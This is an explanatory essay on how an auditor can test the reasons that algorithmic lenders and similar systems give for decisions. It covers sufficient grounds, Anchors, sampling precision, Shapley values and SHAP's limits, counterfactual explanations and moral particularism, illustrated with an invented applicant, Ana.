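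Impossible cases are easy to tell from rare ones when the data are age and years of work, but hard when the data are images or text. *GANchors* (2019) observes that an existing method for finding sufficient reasons tested image classifiers on altered images unlike their training data, and proposes using a generative model to produce realistic ones. The test then depends on a second model, which may have its own gaps.

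### Reasons with exceptions

A strict sufficient ground fails if it has one exception in a million. Many researchers therefore use a weaker standard, on which a reason is sufficient if the decision stays the same with at least some chosen probability δ:

P( f(z) = f(x) | z shares the stated facts with x ) ≥ δ

Here x is the person's file, f is the system's decision, and z is a file drawn at random from a population. The probability on the left is the reason's precision. "Arrears" passes for Ana if δ is 70% but not if it is 75%. Setting δ at 100% restores the strict standard, provided every possible file has some chance of being drawn.

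The choice of population now matters even when everyone agrees on which combinations of features are possible. *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that researchers often either take files from a real dataset or assume that the features are independent. A third option is to treat every combination as equally likely. These three approaches give different results for the invented lender.

| Reason for refusal | Real applicants | Features drawn independently | All combinations equally likely |
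|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings | 57% | 50% | 75% |
| Arrears | 72% | 79% | 75% |
| Arrears and low savings | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New job and low savings | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two strict grounds stay at 100% throughout, while the other figures change by up to 25 percentage points. A lender that wanted to defend "low savings" would choose the last column, which weights rare and common combinations equally. A claim such as "this reason holds in 75% of cases" can't be interpreted unless the lender states which cases it means.

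Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022) build this requirement into their definitions in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. They call the population the *context* and define the *probability of sufficiency* of a fact c for a decision y as P(y | c) over that context, which is the same as precision. The *probability of necessity* is P(c | y), the share of people with the decision who have the fact. For the invented lender, the ground of a new job and low savings has a probability of sufficiency of 100%. Its probability of necessity is 54%, because 140 of the 260 refusals involve both facts. From the second figure, the auditor can infer that the lender has other grounds for refusing people.

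Other researchers define a fact's necessity by how often the decision changes when the fact is absent. Watson and colleagues explain why they reject this definition with an invented applicant, Anne, who wants to know whether she needs a degree to get a loan. In her sample of 100 people, 15 got loans, and only 5 of those had degrees. By Watson and colleagues' definition, the probability of necessity is therefore one third, and a degree is largely unnecessary. By the other definition, the necessity of a degree is 80%, because the lender refused 40 of the 50 people without one. Watson and colleagues reply that this figure measures how far *lacking* a degree is sufficient for a refusal.

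An auditor may also see "sufficiency" used in almost the opposite sense. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents a system called Lewis that gives each feature a "sufficiency score". For someone refused a loan, this is the probability that the lender would have approved her if that feature had been different. In the paper's example, the purpose of Maeve's loan has a score of 28%, so she would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the money for furniture. If Ana's savings could change without affecting anything else about her, their score would be 100%, since adequate savings would have got her the loan. But low savings are not a sufficient ground for refusing her. Lewis measures whether a change would be enough to *reverse* the refusal, which is closer to recourse.

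The condition that nothing else is affected matters to Galhotra and colleagues because changing one feature in real life often changes others. Ana, for example, might have to take a new job to build up her savings. Lewis allows for such effects with a diagram of which features cause which. An auditor testing a sufficient ground usually doesn't need such a diagram, because she has to know which combinations of facts can occur together, but not how a person would get from one to another.

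### How many cases to check

The invented lender has eight possible files, so the auditor can check them all. With thirty yes/no features, a reason that fixes two leaves 2²⁸ combinations of the others, or about 268 million. If she cannot run the system that many times, she can test a random sample of cases that satisfy the reason and see whether any gets a different decision.

Suppose the true precision of a reason is 99%. Each random draw has a 99% chance of getting the stated decision, and the chance that n independent draws all get it is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So if the auditor draws 299 cases and finds no exception, she can be 95% confident that the precision is at least 99%, meaning that a less precise reason would have produced at least one exception in more than 95% of such samples.

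| Random draws with no exception | Precision supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Software may check far fewer cases than its user assumes. PyXAI tests whether a reason is sufficient by trying 50 random cases by default. Even if none of them changes the decision, the test supports a precision of only about 94%.

The auditor can't guarantee that a reason is sufficient, however many cases she draws. A reason that fails for one person in 1,000 will pass a test of 299 draws about 74% of the time. If the lender claims that its rule has no exceptions, she should report that she found none in 299 cases, without saying that the reason guarantees the decision.

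She also needs fresh draws for the final test. If she tries 100 candidate reasons, each with a precision just under 99%, she can expect about five to pass by luck. She therefore can't rely much on the 95% confidence level if she reports reasons that passed on the same draws she used to find them.

### Letting a program find the reason

If the lender gives no reason, or the reason it gives fails the test, the auditor can look for one that would pass. The best-known tool for this comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An *anchor* is a rule that applies to the person in question and, with high confidence, has at least a chosen precision. Among such rules, the method aims for the one with the greatest coverage. It needs only the system's outputs, so it works on any model.

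*MAnchors* (2025) describes the search. The program starts with an empty rule and tries adding each fact about the person in turn. It estimates each resulting rule's precision by randomly altering the person's other features and running the model on the altered cases. It runs more of these trials on the rules that are hardest to tell apart. If any rule reaches the target precision, the program returns the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise it keeps the most precise rule and tries adding another fact.

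Suppose the program draws its cases for Ana from the lender's real applicants. Of the rules with one fact, "arrears" has the highest precision at 72%, so the program keeps it. Adding low savings raises the precision to 100%, so the program returns "arrears and low savings", which covers 120 applicants in every 1,000. It never tests "new job and low savings", which covers 140, because it discarded the rules "new job" and "low savings" in the first round. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the standard software carries several rules forward from each round, which makes such misses less likely.

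*A Sea of Words* also points out two differences between the definition and the software. First, the software looks for the shortest rule, because coverage can take a lot of computation to measure and short rules usually cover more cases. An early version of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), explicitly aimed for short rules, partly because they are easier to read. Second, the usual target is 95% precision, so an anchor may be wrong about one case in twenty. A lender that presents an anchor to Ana as a rule it always follows overstates what the software has found.

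Watson and colleagues compared Anchors with their own method, LENS, on 100 cases from a German credit dataset. With the target precision set at 90%, Anchors returned rules that fell short of the target in 14 cases, and LENS in none. The default settings for Anchors allow a 10% chance of falling short, so 14 cases in 100 is not far above that. LENS avoids falling short by examining every candidate rule instead of building one up fact by fact. It returns every rule that meets the target, unless the user would prefer another that also meets it. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that examining every rule becomes impractical when there are very many features.

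### Reasons that are too long or too narrow

When an applicant's estimated risk is close to the threshold, almost any feature might change the decision, and a ground that guarantees it may have to include most of her file. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that strict sufficient reasons are commonly criticized for this length. Allowing a few exceptions usually makes the reasons shorter. Grouping features can also help, as when Watson and colleagues studied a spam filter and treated an email as about ten parts, such as the sender's address and the subject line, instead of as thousands of numbers. If the shortest ground an auditor can find still has twenty conditions, the lender has no simple rule for such cases, and a letter that gives one or two facts as though they guaranteed the decision is false.

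A reason can also pass the test by applying to almost nobody. "She is 43, earns £31,250, has been in her job for 61 days and has £212 in savings" may have a precision of 100% only because no other applicant fits. It is barely more general than "because she is Ana", which is not a reason on Schauer's account. The remedy is to report coverage next to precision and, when two reasons are equally precise, to prefer the broader one. Ranges such as "less than £500 in savings" should also replace exact figures. However, the Alan Turing Institute warns in its entry on Anchors that dividing a continuous feature into ranges can create arbitrary boundaries.

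Narrow reasons are also harder to check against past decisions. An auditor needs about 2,500 applications to find 299 people with arrears and low savings, who make up 12% of applicants. She needs about 299,000 if the reason covers only one applicant in 1,000. If she can run the system herself, she can construct the cases instead, but she has to justify the values she chooses for the other features.

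### What computers can and cannot find quickly

How hard it is to find a sufficient reason depends on the kind of model and on what the auditor asks for. A decision tree tests features one after another and reaches a decision at the end of each branch. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that a program can quickly check whether a given set of facts is sufficient for a tree's decision. It can therefore also find a minimal sufficient reason quickly, by dropping facts one at a time and checking whether the rest are still sufficient.

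Finding a sufficient reason for a tree's decision is much harder if it must be the shortest one. No efficient method can always do this unless P = NP, which would mean that computers could quickly solve a huge class of problems that most experts think they cannot. Arenas and colleagues prove that the same is true of finding a minimal reason that allows exceptions, even if it need not be the shortest.

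The second result arises because adding a condition to a reason can lower its precision. "Arrears" has a precision of 72% for the invented lender's refusals, but "arrears and new job" has only 46%. Dropping conditions one at a time can therefore miss a shorter reason that meets the target. In an example from Arenas and colleagues, a reason with three conditions meets a target of 5/8. Dropping any one condition takes the precision below the target, but dropping all three meets it again. Someone who tried only single removals would wrongly conclude that all three conditions were needed.

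The problem becomes easy again for trees that follow a *monotone rule*, in which each feature can push the decision only one way. The invented lender's rule is not monotone, because a new job counts against some applicants and in favour of others. These results also concern the worst case, and Arenas and colleagues found that general-purpose logic solvers could handle practical examples.

Finding the shortest reason is harder still for neural networks. Darwiche and Hirth's method avoids this difficulty for models that can be rewritten as a suitable logical circuit. Researchers have rewritten some neural networks and several simpler kinds of model this way. A program can then compute the complete reason for a decision in time proportional to the circuit's size, even if the decision has too many minimal reasons to list.

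*Unifying Formal Explanations*, from February 2026, finds that explaining a model's behaviour as a whole can be easier than explaining a single decision. Its *global* reasons are sets of features that settle the decision with a high enough probability on average over everyone. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so a program can find a minimal global reason by dropping features one at a time. This is efficient even for a neural network if the program draws its cases from a fixed dataset. The problem remains hard for single decisions, and the paper proves that in general no efficient method can guarantee a reason within a fixed factor of the shortest one's length.

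For the invented lender, two random applicants with the same savings and arrears records get the same decision about 83% of the time. That figure might be useful to a bank considering buying the system, but Ana can't use it to work out which of her facts were enough for the decision she got.

### Building decisions from stated conditions

All these methods start with a finished system and then look for the grounds for its decisions. The alternative is to build the system so that it derives each decision from explicit conditions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, takes this approach with VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials.

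In VERDICT, a language model translates the trial's entry requirements and the patient's record into separate conditions. It marks each fact about the patient as observed, filled in under a stated policy, or unknown. A logic solver then checks whether the patient could meet all the requirements. It finds her ineligible only if she would fail them whatever the values of the unknown facts, so a finding of ineligibility proves that the observed and filled-in facts are sufficient grounds for the decision. A finding of eligibility is weaker because it may depend on unknown facts having values that meet the requirements, and VERDICT lists these as assumptions. The solver also computes the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.

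This structure did not make VERDICT less accurate. On 552 patient-trial pairs, using the language model GPT-4.1, it scored 0.900 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false matches. The best system that let the language model decide directly scored 0.884. On another 363 pairs, with GPT-5-mini, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776. The second comparison is more informative because the correct answers for the first set came mostly from a panel of language models, with a clinician checking a sample.

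The researchers also tested the reasons given by systems in which the language model decides directly. They took patients whom a system had rejected, edited their records so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the system again. The decision changed in at most 65.0% of cases, and for one system in only 26.6%. This suggests that the systems left out other obstacles. Even when the researchers told one system to list every change the patient needed, the decision changed in only 57.7% of cases. The stated reasons could still have been sufficient, because a decision can stay the same when one sufficient ground is removed and another remains. Ana's new job and low savings, for example, would still be enough to refuse her if her arrears disappeared. The figures are rough, because a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edited records to be valid. The language models date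 from 2025, and newer ones may do better, although GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1 in the one system that ran on both.

The researchers gave the direct systems an explicit policy for handling missing information, but even with the most help, the systems reached the decision the policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases. If such a system gave "our policy on missing test results" as the ground for a rejection, an auditor would soon find a case where the same policy required rejection but the system decided otherwise, which would show that the stated ground was not sufficient.

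VERDICT's solver always applies the policy to the conditions the language model produces, even when those conditions are wrong. Of the 59 decisions in the second set that disagreed with the official answers, 10 arose from mistranslated text and 31 from assumptions about missing information that differed from those behind the official answers. An auditor of such a system can spend less time checking how it reasons from the conditions and more time checking whether the conditions match the file. A lender whose application forms have a separate box for each fact would avoid most of the translation, but would still have to decide what to assume when an applicant leaves a box blank.

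## Testing whether a factor counted towards the decision

A single exception refutes the claim that a reason was a sufficient ground, but not the claim that it was a factor. To test whether it was a factor, the auditor has to measure its effect. The size of that effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on what she measures and whom she compares the applicant with, so she should decide both before she runs the model.

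### What the factor is supposed to have raised

A fact can have different effects on the model's risk score, the chance that the lender refuses, and the real risk of default. Ana's new job lowered her risk score but did not affect the decision, because the lender would have refused her without it too. Yet the lender refuses 42% of applicants with a new job and only 18% of the others, so someone who looked only at refusal rates would conclude that a new job counts against an applicant. Measuring how a new job affects the real risk of default requires repayment records.

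Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish such claims by what would make a feature irrelevant. A feature is irrelevant to the model if changing it never changes the output. It is irrelevant as information if it reveals nothing more about the outcome once the other features are known. Suppose a lender records salary twice, from two sources that always agree, and its model averages the two columns. Neither column adds information to the other, so the lender can truthfully say that it could drop one without losing accuracy. But altering either column alone changes the output, so an auditor can truthfully say that the model relies on both.

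Changing a fact in an applicant's file can also affect the decision differently from changing it in her life. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes a bank that grants a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal the customer's first deposit plus three tenths of her income. If an auditor adds 10,000 to the income in her file and changes nothing else, the bank's total rises by 10,000. If she really earns 10,000 more, her savings also rise by 3,000, and the total rises by 25,000. In this example, everyone with savings above a million also rents a safety deposit box, so everyone with a box gets a loan. A model might learn that pattern, but it would be absurd to advise an applicant to rent a box, because renting one wouldn't increase her income or savings.

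To test whether the system used a fact, an auditor should change that fact, hold the other recorded facts fixed, and see whether the score changes. Checking only the yes/no decision would miss the effect of Ana's arrears, which raised her estimate without changing the result.

### Rerunning the model near the applicant

The simplest test is to change one fact in the file, leave the rest alone and run the model again. This test gave +14 points for Ana's low savings, +6 for her arrears and −10 for her new job. With a numerical feature, the auditor also has to choose the new value, since raising someone's savings from £200 to £500 may have no effect, while raising them to £20,000 would have a large one.

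Effects measured this way need not add up to the total difference in risk. The effects of Ana's three features add up to 10 points, but her risk is 25 points above that of an applicant with none of them. If a model has hundreds of features, an auditor would also find it hard to read hundreds of separate reruns. *Feature attribution* methods summarize the model's behaviour by giving each feature one number for its contribution to one output.

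LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), from the researchers who later devised Anchors, does this by fitting a simpler model. It generates files that resemble the applicant's, runs the real model on all of them, and then fits a linear formula to the results:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Each weight w is the number of points the formula adds for one more unit of that feature. Freiesleben and colleagues measure the fit by the average squared gap between the formula and the real model over the generated files. An auditor should ask for this figure, because the weights describe the model only as well as the formula fits it.

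The weights also depend on which files LIME generates. If it uses only Ana's file and the three that differ from hers in one fact, the formula fits perfectly and reproduces the one-change results: savings +14, arrears +6, new job −10. If it counts all eight possible files equally, the weights become +11.3 for savings, +15.3 for arrears and +0.3 for the new job. The new job, which helped Ana most, now appears to have counted slightly against her, because the wider neighbourhood mixes people whom a new job helps with people whom it harms. The formula is also more than 8 points out for one of the eight files.

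### Dividing the difference between two applicants

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the 1950s as a way to share a team's winnings among its players. In a credit model, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a comparison case. An auditor starts with the comparison case, changes its features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score moves with each change. The auditor repeats this for every possible order of the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average of the score changes recorded for it.

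In symbols, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here m is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison case's values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i also takes the applicant's value.

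Three features can be ordered in only six ways. The table compares Ana with an applicant who has none of her three features and whose estimated risk is 5%.

| Order in which Ana's facts arrive | Low savings | New job | Arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, job, arrears | +5 | +14 | +6 |
| Savings, arrears, job | +5 | −10 | +30 |
| Job, savings, arrears | +12 | +7 | +6 |
| Job, arrears, savings | +14 | +7 | +4 |
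| Arrears, savings, job | +14 | −10 | +21 |
| Arrears, job, savings | +14 | −10 | +21 |
| **Average** | **+10.7** | **−0.3** | **+14.7** |

The averages add up to the 25 points that separate the two applicants, apart from rounding. Arrears come out as the largest factor, followed by low savings.

The main argument for dividing the points this way is a uniqueness theorem, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates. Only Shapley's method has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the whole difference. Two features that always have the same effect get the same share. A feature that never has any effect gets zero. If a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two smaller models.

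A method can have all four properties and still produce numbers that are hard to interpret. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that the size of a Shapley value doesn't correspond to anything tangible, such as the effect of a feature within the model. In Ana's case, low savings have a share of 10.7 points, but they add 5, 12 or 14 points depending on what else is in the file. The new job's share is only −0.3 because it averages effects that range from −10 to +14. A lender could correctly report these numbers as shares of a 25-point gap, but it could not tell Ana that her estimate would fall by 10.7 points if she saved more.

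### The comparison case can change the answer

A model cannot run on a file with blanks, so any method that removes a feature has to fill in another value. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes averaging the output over every way of filling the blanks. SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, usually fills them from a sample of real files. Each choice is a different comparison case, and the two give very different results for Ana.

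| Ana compared with | Average risk of the comparison cases | Arrears | Low savings | New job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of her features | 5% | +14.7 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| All approved applicants | 8.2% | +12.4 | +9.2 | +0.2 |
| All applicants | 13.7% | +9.6 | +7.6 | −1.0 |
| All eight combinations, equally weighted | 20.4% | +5.5 | +6.5 | −2.3 |
| The nearest approved applicant | 16% | 0 | +14 | 0 |

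Arrears are the top factor in the first three rows, and low savings in the last two. The figure for the new job changes sign twice. Every figure is correct for its own comparison, so a lender that can choose the comparison after seeing the table can choose which fact to give as the main reason.

In the last row, the two applicants differ only in savings, so savings get all 14 points. Ana's arrears get zero because both applicants have arrears, so the zero doesn't show that the model ignored them.

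The choice of comparison case matters even in a model with no interactions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* gives a feature's share in a linear model as β(x − μ), when SHAP fills each gap without regard to the applicant's other features. Here β is the feature's weight in the model, x is the applicant's value and μ is the average value. If each £1,000 of debt adds half a point of risk and the average applicant owes £10,000, someone who owes £6,000 gets −2 points for debt, which counts in her favour. If she were compared with someone who owes nothing, the same debt would add 3 points and count against her.

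Some versions of the method fill the gaps only with values from people who share the features already in place. This avoids impossible combinations, but it can credit a feature the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one it does use. When the claim is about what influenced the system, the auditor should prefer the version that fills the gaps independently of the features in place, and check separately for impossible combinations.

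### Comparing people with similar applicants who succeeded

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know why she failed when people like her succeeded. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question by comparing the applicant with the 100 most similar past cases that the model decided the other way. The rest of the calculation is ordinary SHAP. Because a Shapley value by itself doesn't show which way to change a feature, the method also reports a direction for each one, which is up if the feature's average among the successful neighbours is higher than the applicant's value and down if it is lower.

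If the invented lender has records of 2,000 applicants, about 140 have arrears, a new job and adequate savings, and the lender approved them all. Ana's 100 nearest successful neighbours therefore differ from her only in savings. The method attributes all 14 points to her low savings and marks savings as the thing to raise.

Albini and colleagues tested the method on two credit datasets and one of wine ratings, with up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. They assumed that people would change only the few features with the highest scores, in the reported direction, and measured how much those features had to change before the model's decision changed. Their method beat ordinary SHAP more often than it lost on all three datasets, whether SHAP used all the training cases, those with the opposite label or those with the opposite prediction. The changes it led to also produced cases that were closer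 to real ones.

The comparison was a little generous to the new method, which used directions tailored to each person, while ordinary SHAP had to use one direction per feature for everybody, based on overall correlations. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore have come from the directions rather than the scores. The test also measured recourse, or how well the scores help people get a different result. It does not show that the top-scoring feature is the best answer to "What counted against me?"

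Freiesleben and colleagues consider this the most promising method for factors, but they still reject it. They argue that it relies heavily on the model's predictions for cases far from the person's, so it cannot reliably show even that the model is wrong about some case close to hers.

The objection is strong against ordinary SHAP, which compares Ana with everyone. Albini and colleagues chose near neighbours to avoid this problem. Their method still runs the model on hybrid files, which take some features from the applicant and some from a neighbour. But a hybrid differs from the applicant only in the features taken from the neighbour, so on any ordinary measure of distance it is no further from the applicant than the neighbour is. How far the objection applies to their method therefore depends on how near the neighbours are.

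The method takes the 100 nearest successful applicants, however much they differ from the person being assessed, and someone whose risk is well above the threshold may have no successful neighbours who resemble her. Even Ana's result depends on how many past applicants are in the lender's records. If there were only 1,000, 70 of the 100 would match her in everything but savings, and the other 30 would differ from her in two facts. If those 30 were a typical mix, low savings would get about 11.5 points and arrears about 3.7.

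An auditor can deal with this objection by setting a maximum distance in advance, using only the neighbours within it, and reporting that there is no suitable comparison if there are none. The objection matters for Freiesleben and colleagues because they want to find errors in the model close to the applicant, and distant cases don't help with that. It matters less if the lender claims that Ana's arrears raised her risk above that of a typical customer, because that claim is about distant cases.

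### What an attribution score cannot show

You can't safely infer from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the feature has no effect, though many people do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SHAP and every other method that is *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the average output of the comparison cases, and *linear*, meaning that a feature which doesn't interact with others gets the score it would get on its own.

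A model with one feature illustrates the problem. Suppose a lender uses only income to estimate risk, and its estimate is 30% for an applicant and averages 20% for the comparison cases. Completeness requires the score for income to be 10 percentage points, whether a small pay rise would increase or reduce her estimated risk. The score depends on the difference between her estimate and the average, so it doesn't measure the slope at her income.

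The theorem generalizes this. For any two ways a model might behave near a person, there are two models, one behaving each way, that give the feature the same score. Someone who has only the score cannot be sure of telling which model she faces any better than by random guessing. The proof requires features that can vary continuously, some comparison cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, where the scores do reveal the slope.

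To see whether this matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables and three images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether small changes in the feature had an unusually large effect. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the model's slope at one point, sometimes did much better on the tables but no better on the images.

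These tests moved each feature by at most 10% of its range, so they measured local effects, while SHAP makes a wider comparison. People do use SHAP to judge local effects, though its defenders can fairly say it was never meant for that. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the survival results.

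A separate line of criticism compares Shapley values with sufficient grounds. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two yes/no features.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
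|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, the first feature is a sufficient ground because the output is 1 whenever that feature is 1, so the second feature is unnecessary. Yet if all four rows are equally likely, the first feature's Shapley value is 0 and the second's is 0.25.

The first feature's average is zero because its contributions cancel. Compared with the third row, it lowers the output by 0.5, and compared with the fourth, its share is +0.5. The second feature also gets its credit from the fourth row, because it has a large effect when the first feature is 0. An auditor would see all this by looking at each comparison separately, but not by looking at the average.

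The same thing happens to Ana if the auditor divides up the refusal itself instead of the estimated risk. The auditor counts a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and compares Ana with an applicant who has none of her features. Arrears and low savings then get half each. The new job gets exactly zero, even though adding it turns an approval into a refusal for an applicant whose only other feature is low savings, and a refusal into an approval for one whose only other feature is arrears.

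It is unclear how often scores cancel in real models. Raskutti and colleagues, who discuss cancellation in a causal version of the method, note that cancellation limits what can be inferred from a zero score, but say they know of no evidence that it happens frequently. *The Explanation Game* (2025) states that the output values in its examples were chosen to produce misleading scores. Such examples show that a factor with a zero score can still be relevant, but not that most zeros are misleading.

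That paper and Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, not to Shapley's way of dividing it. Their replacement sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are a sufficient ground for the decision and to 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it appears in no minimal sufficient reason. They compared the five top-ranked features under both scores on eleven datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers. They conclude that the two scores are essentially uncorrelated, which is fair for the larger datasets but too strong for the smallest.

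For Ana, the replacement gives a score of two thirds to low savings and one sixth each to the new job and arrears. This correctly reflects that low savings appear in both of her minimal sufficient reasons and the others in one each. But arrears, which raised her risk, get the same positive score as the new job, which lowered it. The scores can never be negative, so they cannot show that a fact counted in someone's favour. The replacement measures how much a feature helps guarantee the decision, so an auditor testing a factor needs a different measure.

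Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that appeals to its effectiveness, its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and a paper with more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. They are right, but they judge relevance by sufficient grounds, and a method for measuring factors need not meet that standard. The uniqueness theorem is a better defence. Given a named comparison case, Shapley's is the only way to divide the whole gap between the two scores that has the four properties. The theorem does not justify using SHAP to find out what a small change would do.

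*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose that salary and rent carry almost the same information. Two equally accurate models may then rely on them differently, one more on salary and the other more on rent. A faithful ranking must put salary first for one model and rent first for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both, and a complete one cannot leave the two tied. An audit of one refusal should prioritise faithfulness to the model that made the decision. The lender should then expect its list of top factors to change when it retrains the model, even if hardly any decisions do.

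Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether small changes in ten features together affect the output of a reasonably smooth model. An auditor with full access to the model can usually do that many runs. Attribution scores are more useful for deciding which features to test first, or when the lender will provide scores but not access.

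### Whether the factor made the difference

The largest factor in a decision need not be one whose absence would have changed it. Arrears are Ana's largest factor when she is compared with an applicant who has none of her features, but without them her estimated risk would still have been 24%, which is over the limit. Her low savings are the only fact whose absence alone would have got her the loan.

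A *counterfactual explanation* states a small change in the features that would have changed the decision. Programs find one by searching for the nearest file that gets a different result. Some measure nearness by how many features change, and others by how much each one changes. For Ana, the explanation is "With adequate savings, you would have got the loan."

The second answer is to change both her arrears and her new job. With neither, her risk would be 10%, and the lender would approve her despite her low savings. An auditor can find both answers from Ana's two minimal sufficient reasons, "new job and low savings" and "arrears and low savings". To be approved, she has to change at least one feature in each reason. Low savings appear in both, so changing them is enough. Otherwise she has to change both the new job and the arrears. Létoffé and colleagues describe the general relationship: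 the smallest sets of features that can change a decision are the smallest sets that include at least one feature from every minimal sufficient reason.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) states nine desirable properties of such explanations and proves that some combinations are impossible. For example, a method that names only facts from the person's own record, and guarantees a different decision whatever replaces those facts, cannot always find an explanation. In the paper's example, a program sends a friend to the cinema because it is freezing and she likes reading. If it were hot, the program would choose the beach, but if it were mild, it would still choose the cinema. So "because it is freezing" does not identify a fact whose absence would always change the result, and nothing else about her case does either.

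Combining the compatible properties gives five types of explanation, in two forms. A *necessary* reason is something present whose absence would change the decision. A *sufficient* reason, in this setting, is something absent whose presence would change the decision, so it is sufficient for a different decision, not for the one that was made. Some explanations of each form hold for a whole class of decisions and others for one person.

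Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing programs produce the weakest type of explanation, a change that works for this person if everything else in her file stays the same. "Adequate savings" is such a change for Ana, but it does not guarantee approval in general, because the lender refuses applicants with adequate savings who have arrears and no new job. A stronger explanation would name features that lead to approval in every file that contains them. No single feature does that at the invented lender, but the lender approves everyone who has both adequate savings and a clean payment record.

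Beckers looks for something between these counterfactual explanations and sufficient grounds. He defines an actual cause, roughly, as part of a good sufficient explanation that would have been no better if that part had been different. By this rough definition, Ana's arrears are a cause of her refusal even though removing them would not have prevented it. But her new job is also a cause, as it is on the looser version of Mackie's account, and the auditor still has to rerun the model to learn whether each fact counted for or against her.

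The weaker type of explanation also carries a practical risk. Suppose the lender tells Ana that adequate savings would have got her the loan, and she spends two years saving. By then her job is no longer new. If her arrears are still on file, her estimated risk is now 26%, and the lender refuses her again.

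## Turning factors into general rules

The finding that low savings raised Ana's estimated risk by 14 points applies to Ana's case. But the lender writes "low savings count against you" in thousands of letters, and readers will take it as a rule. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that factors can support such rules, because whether a fact is a good reason often depends on the context and on the values someone compares it with. To test that doubt on the invented lender, the table lists how many percentage points each fact adds to the estimated risk in every context where the fact can occur.

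| Fact added | To a file with neither of the others | To a file with one of the others | To a file with both of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings | +5 | +12 (new job), +14 (arrears) | +14 |
| Past arrears | +21 | +30 (low savings), +4 (new job) | +6 |
| New job | +7 | +14 (low savings), −10 (arrears) | −10 |

Arrears and low savings each raise the risk in every context, though the amount varies. "Low savings count against an applicant" is therefore a true general rule about this lender, and so is "low savings add between 5 and 14 points". The new job is the only factor without a rule of this kind.

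Freiesleben and colleagues use such general rules about factors elsewhere in their paper. One, which they call a monotonicity rule, is that someone with a higher income should, all else equal, have at least as good a chance of a loan. They add that this rule can have justified exceptions, since exceptionally high incomes may go with volatile self-employment. So the difficulty affects some factors much more than others.

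### Reasons that change sides

Moral philosophers have argued about this problem for decades. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of holism about reasons, holds that a change of context can weaken, cancel or reverse a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The red appearance is now a reason to believe the thing is blue, and is no longer even a weak or outweighed reason to believe it is red.

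Similarly, at the invented lender, a new job is a bad sign in most files but a good one in a file with arrears.

Context can also affect a reason without reversing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weighing reasons separates *conditions*, which determine whether a fact is a reason at all, from *modifiers*, which make a reason stronger or weaker. An enabling condition makes a fact a reason when it otherwise would not be, and a disabling condition stops it from being one. In one of Dancy's examples, someone's need for help remains a reason to help them, but it is a stronger reason if nobody else is around and a weaker one if the trouble is their own fault.

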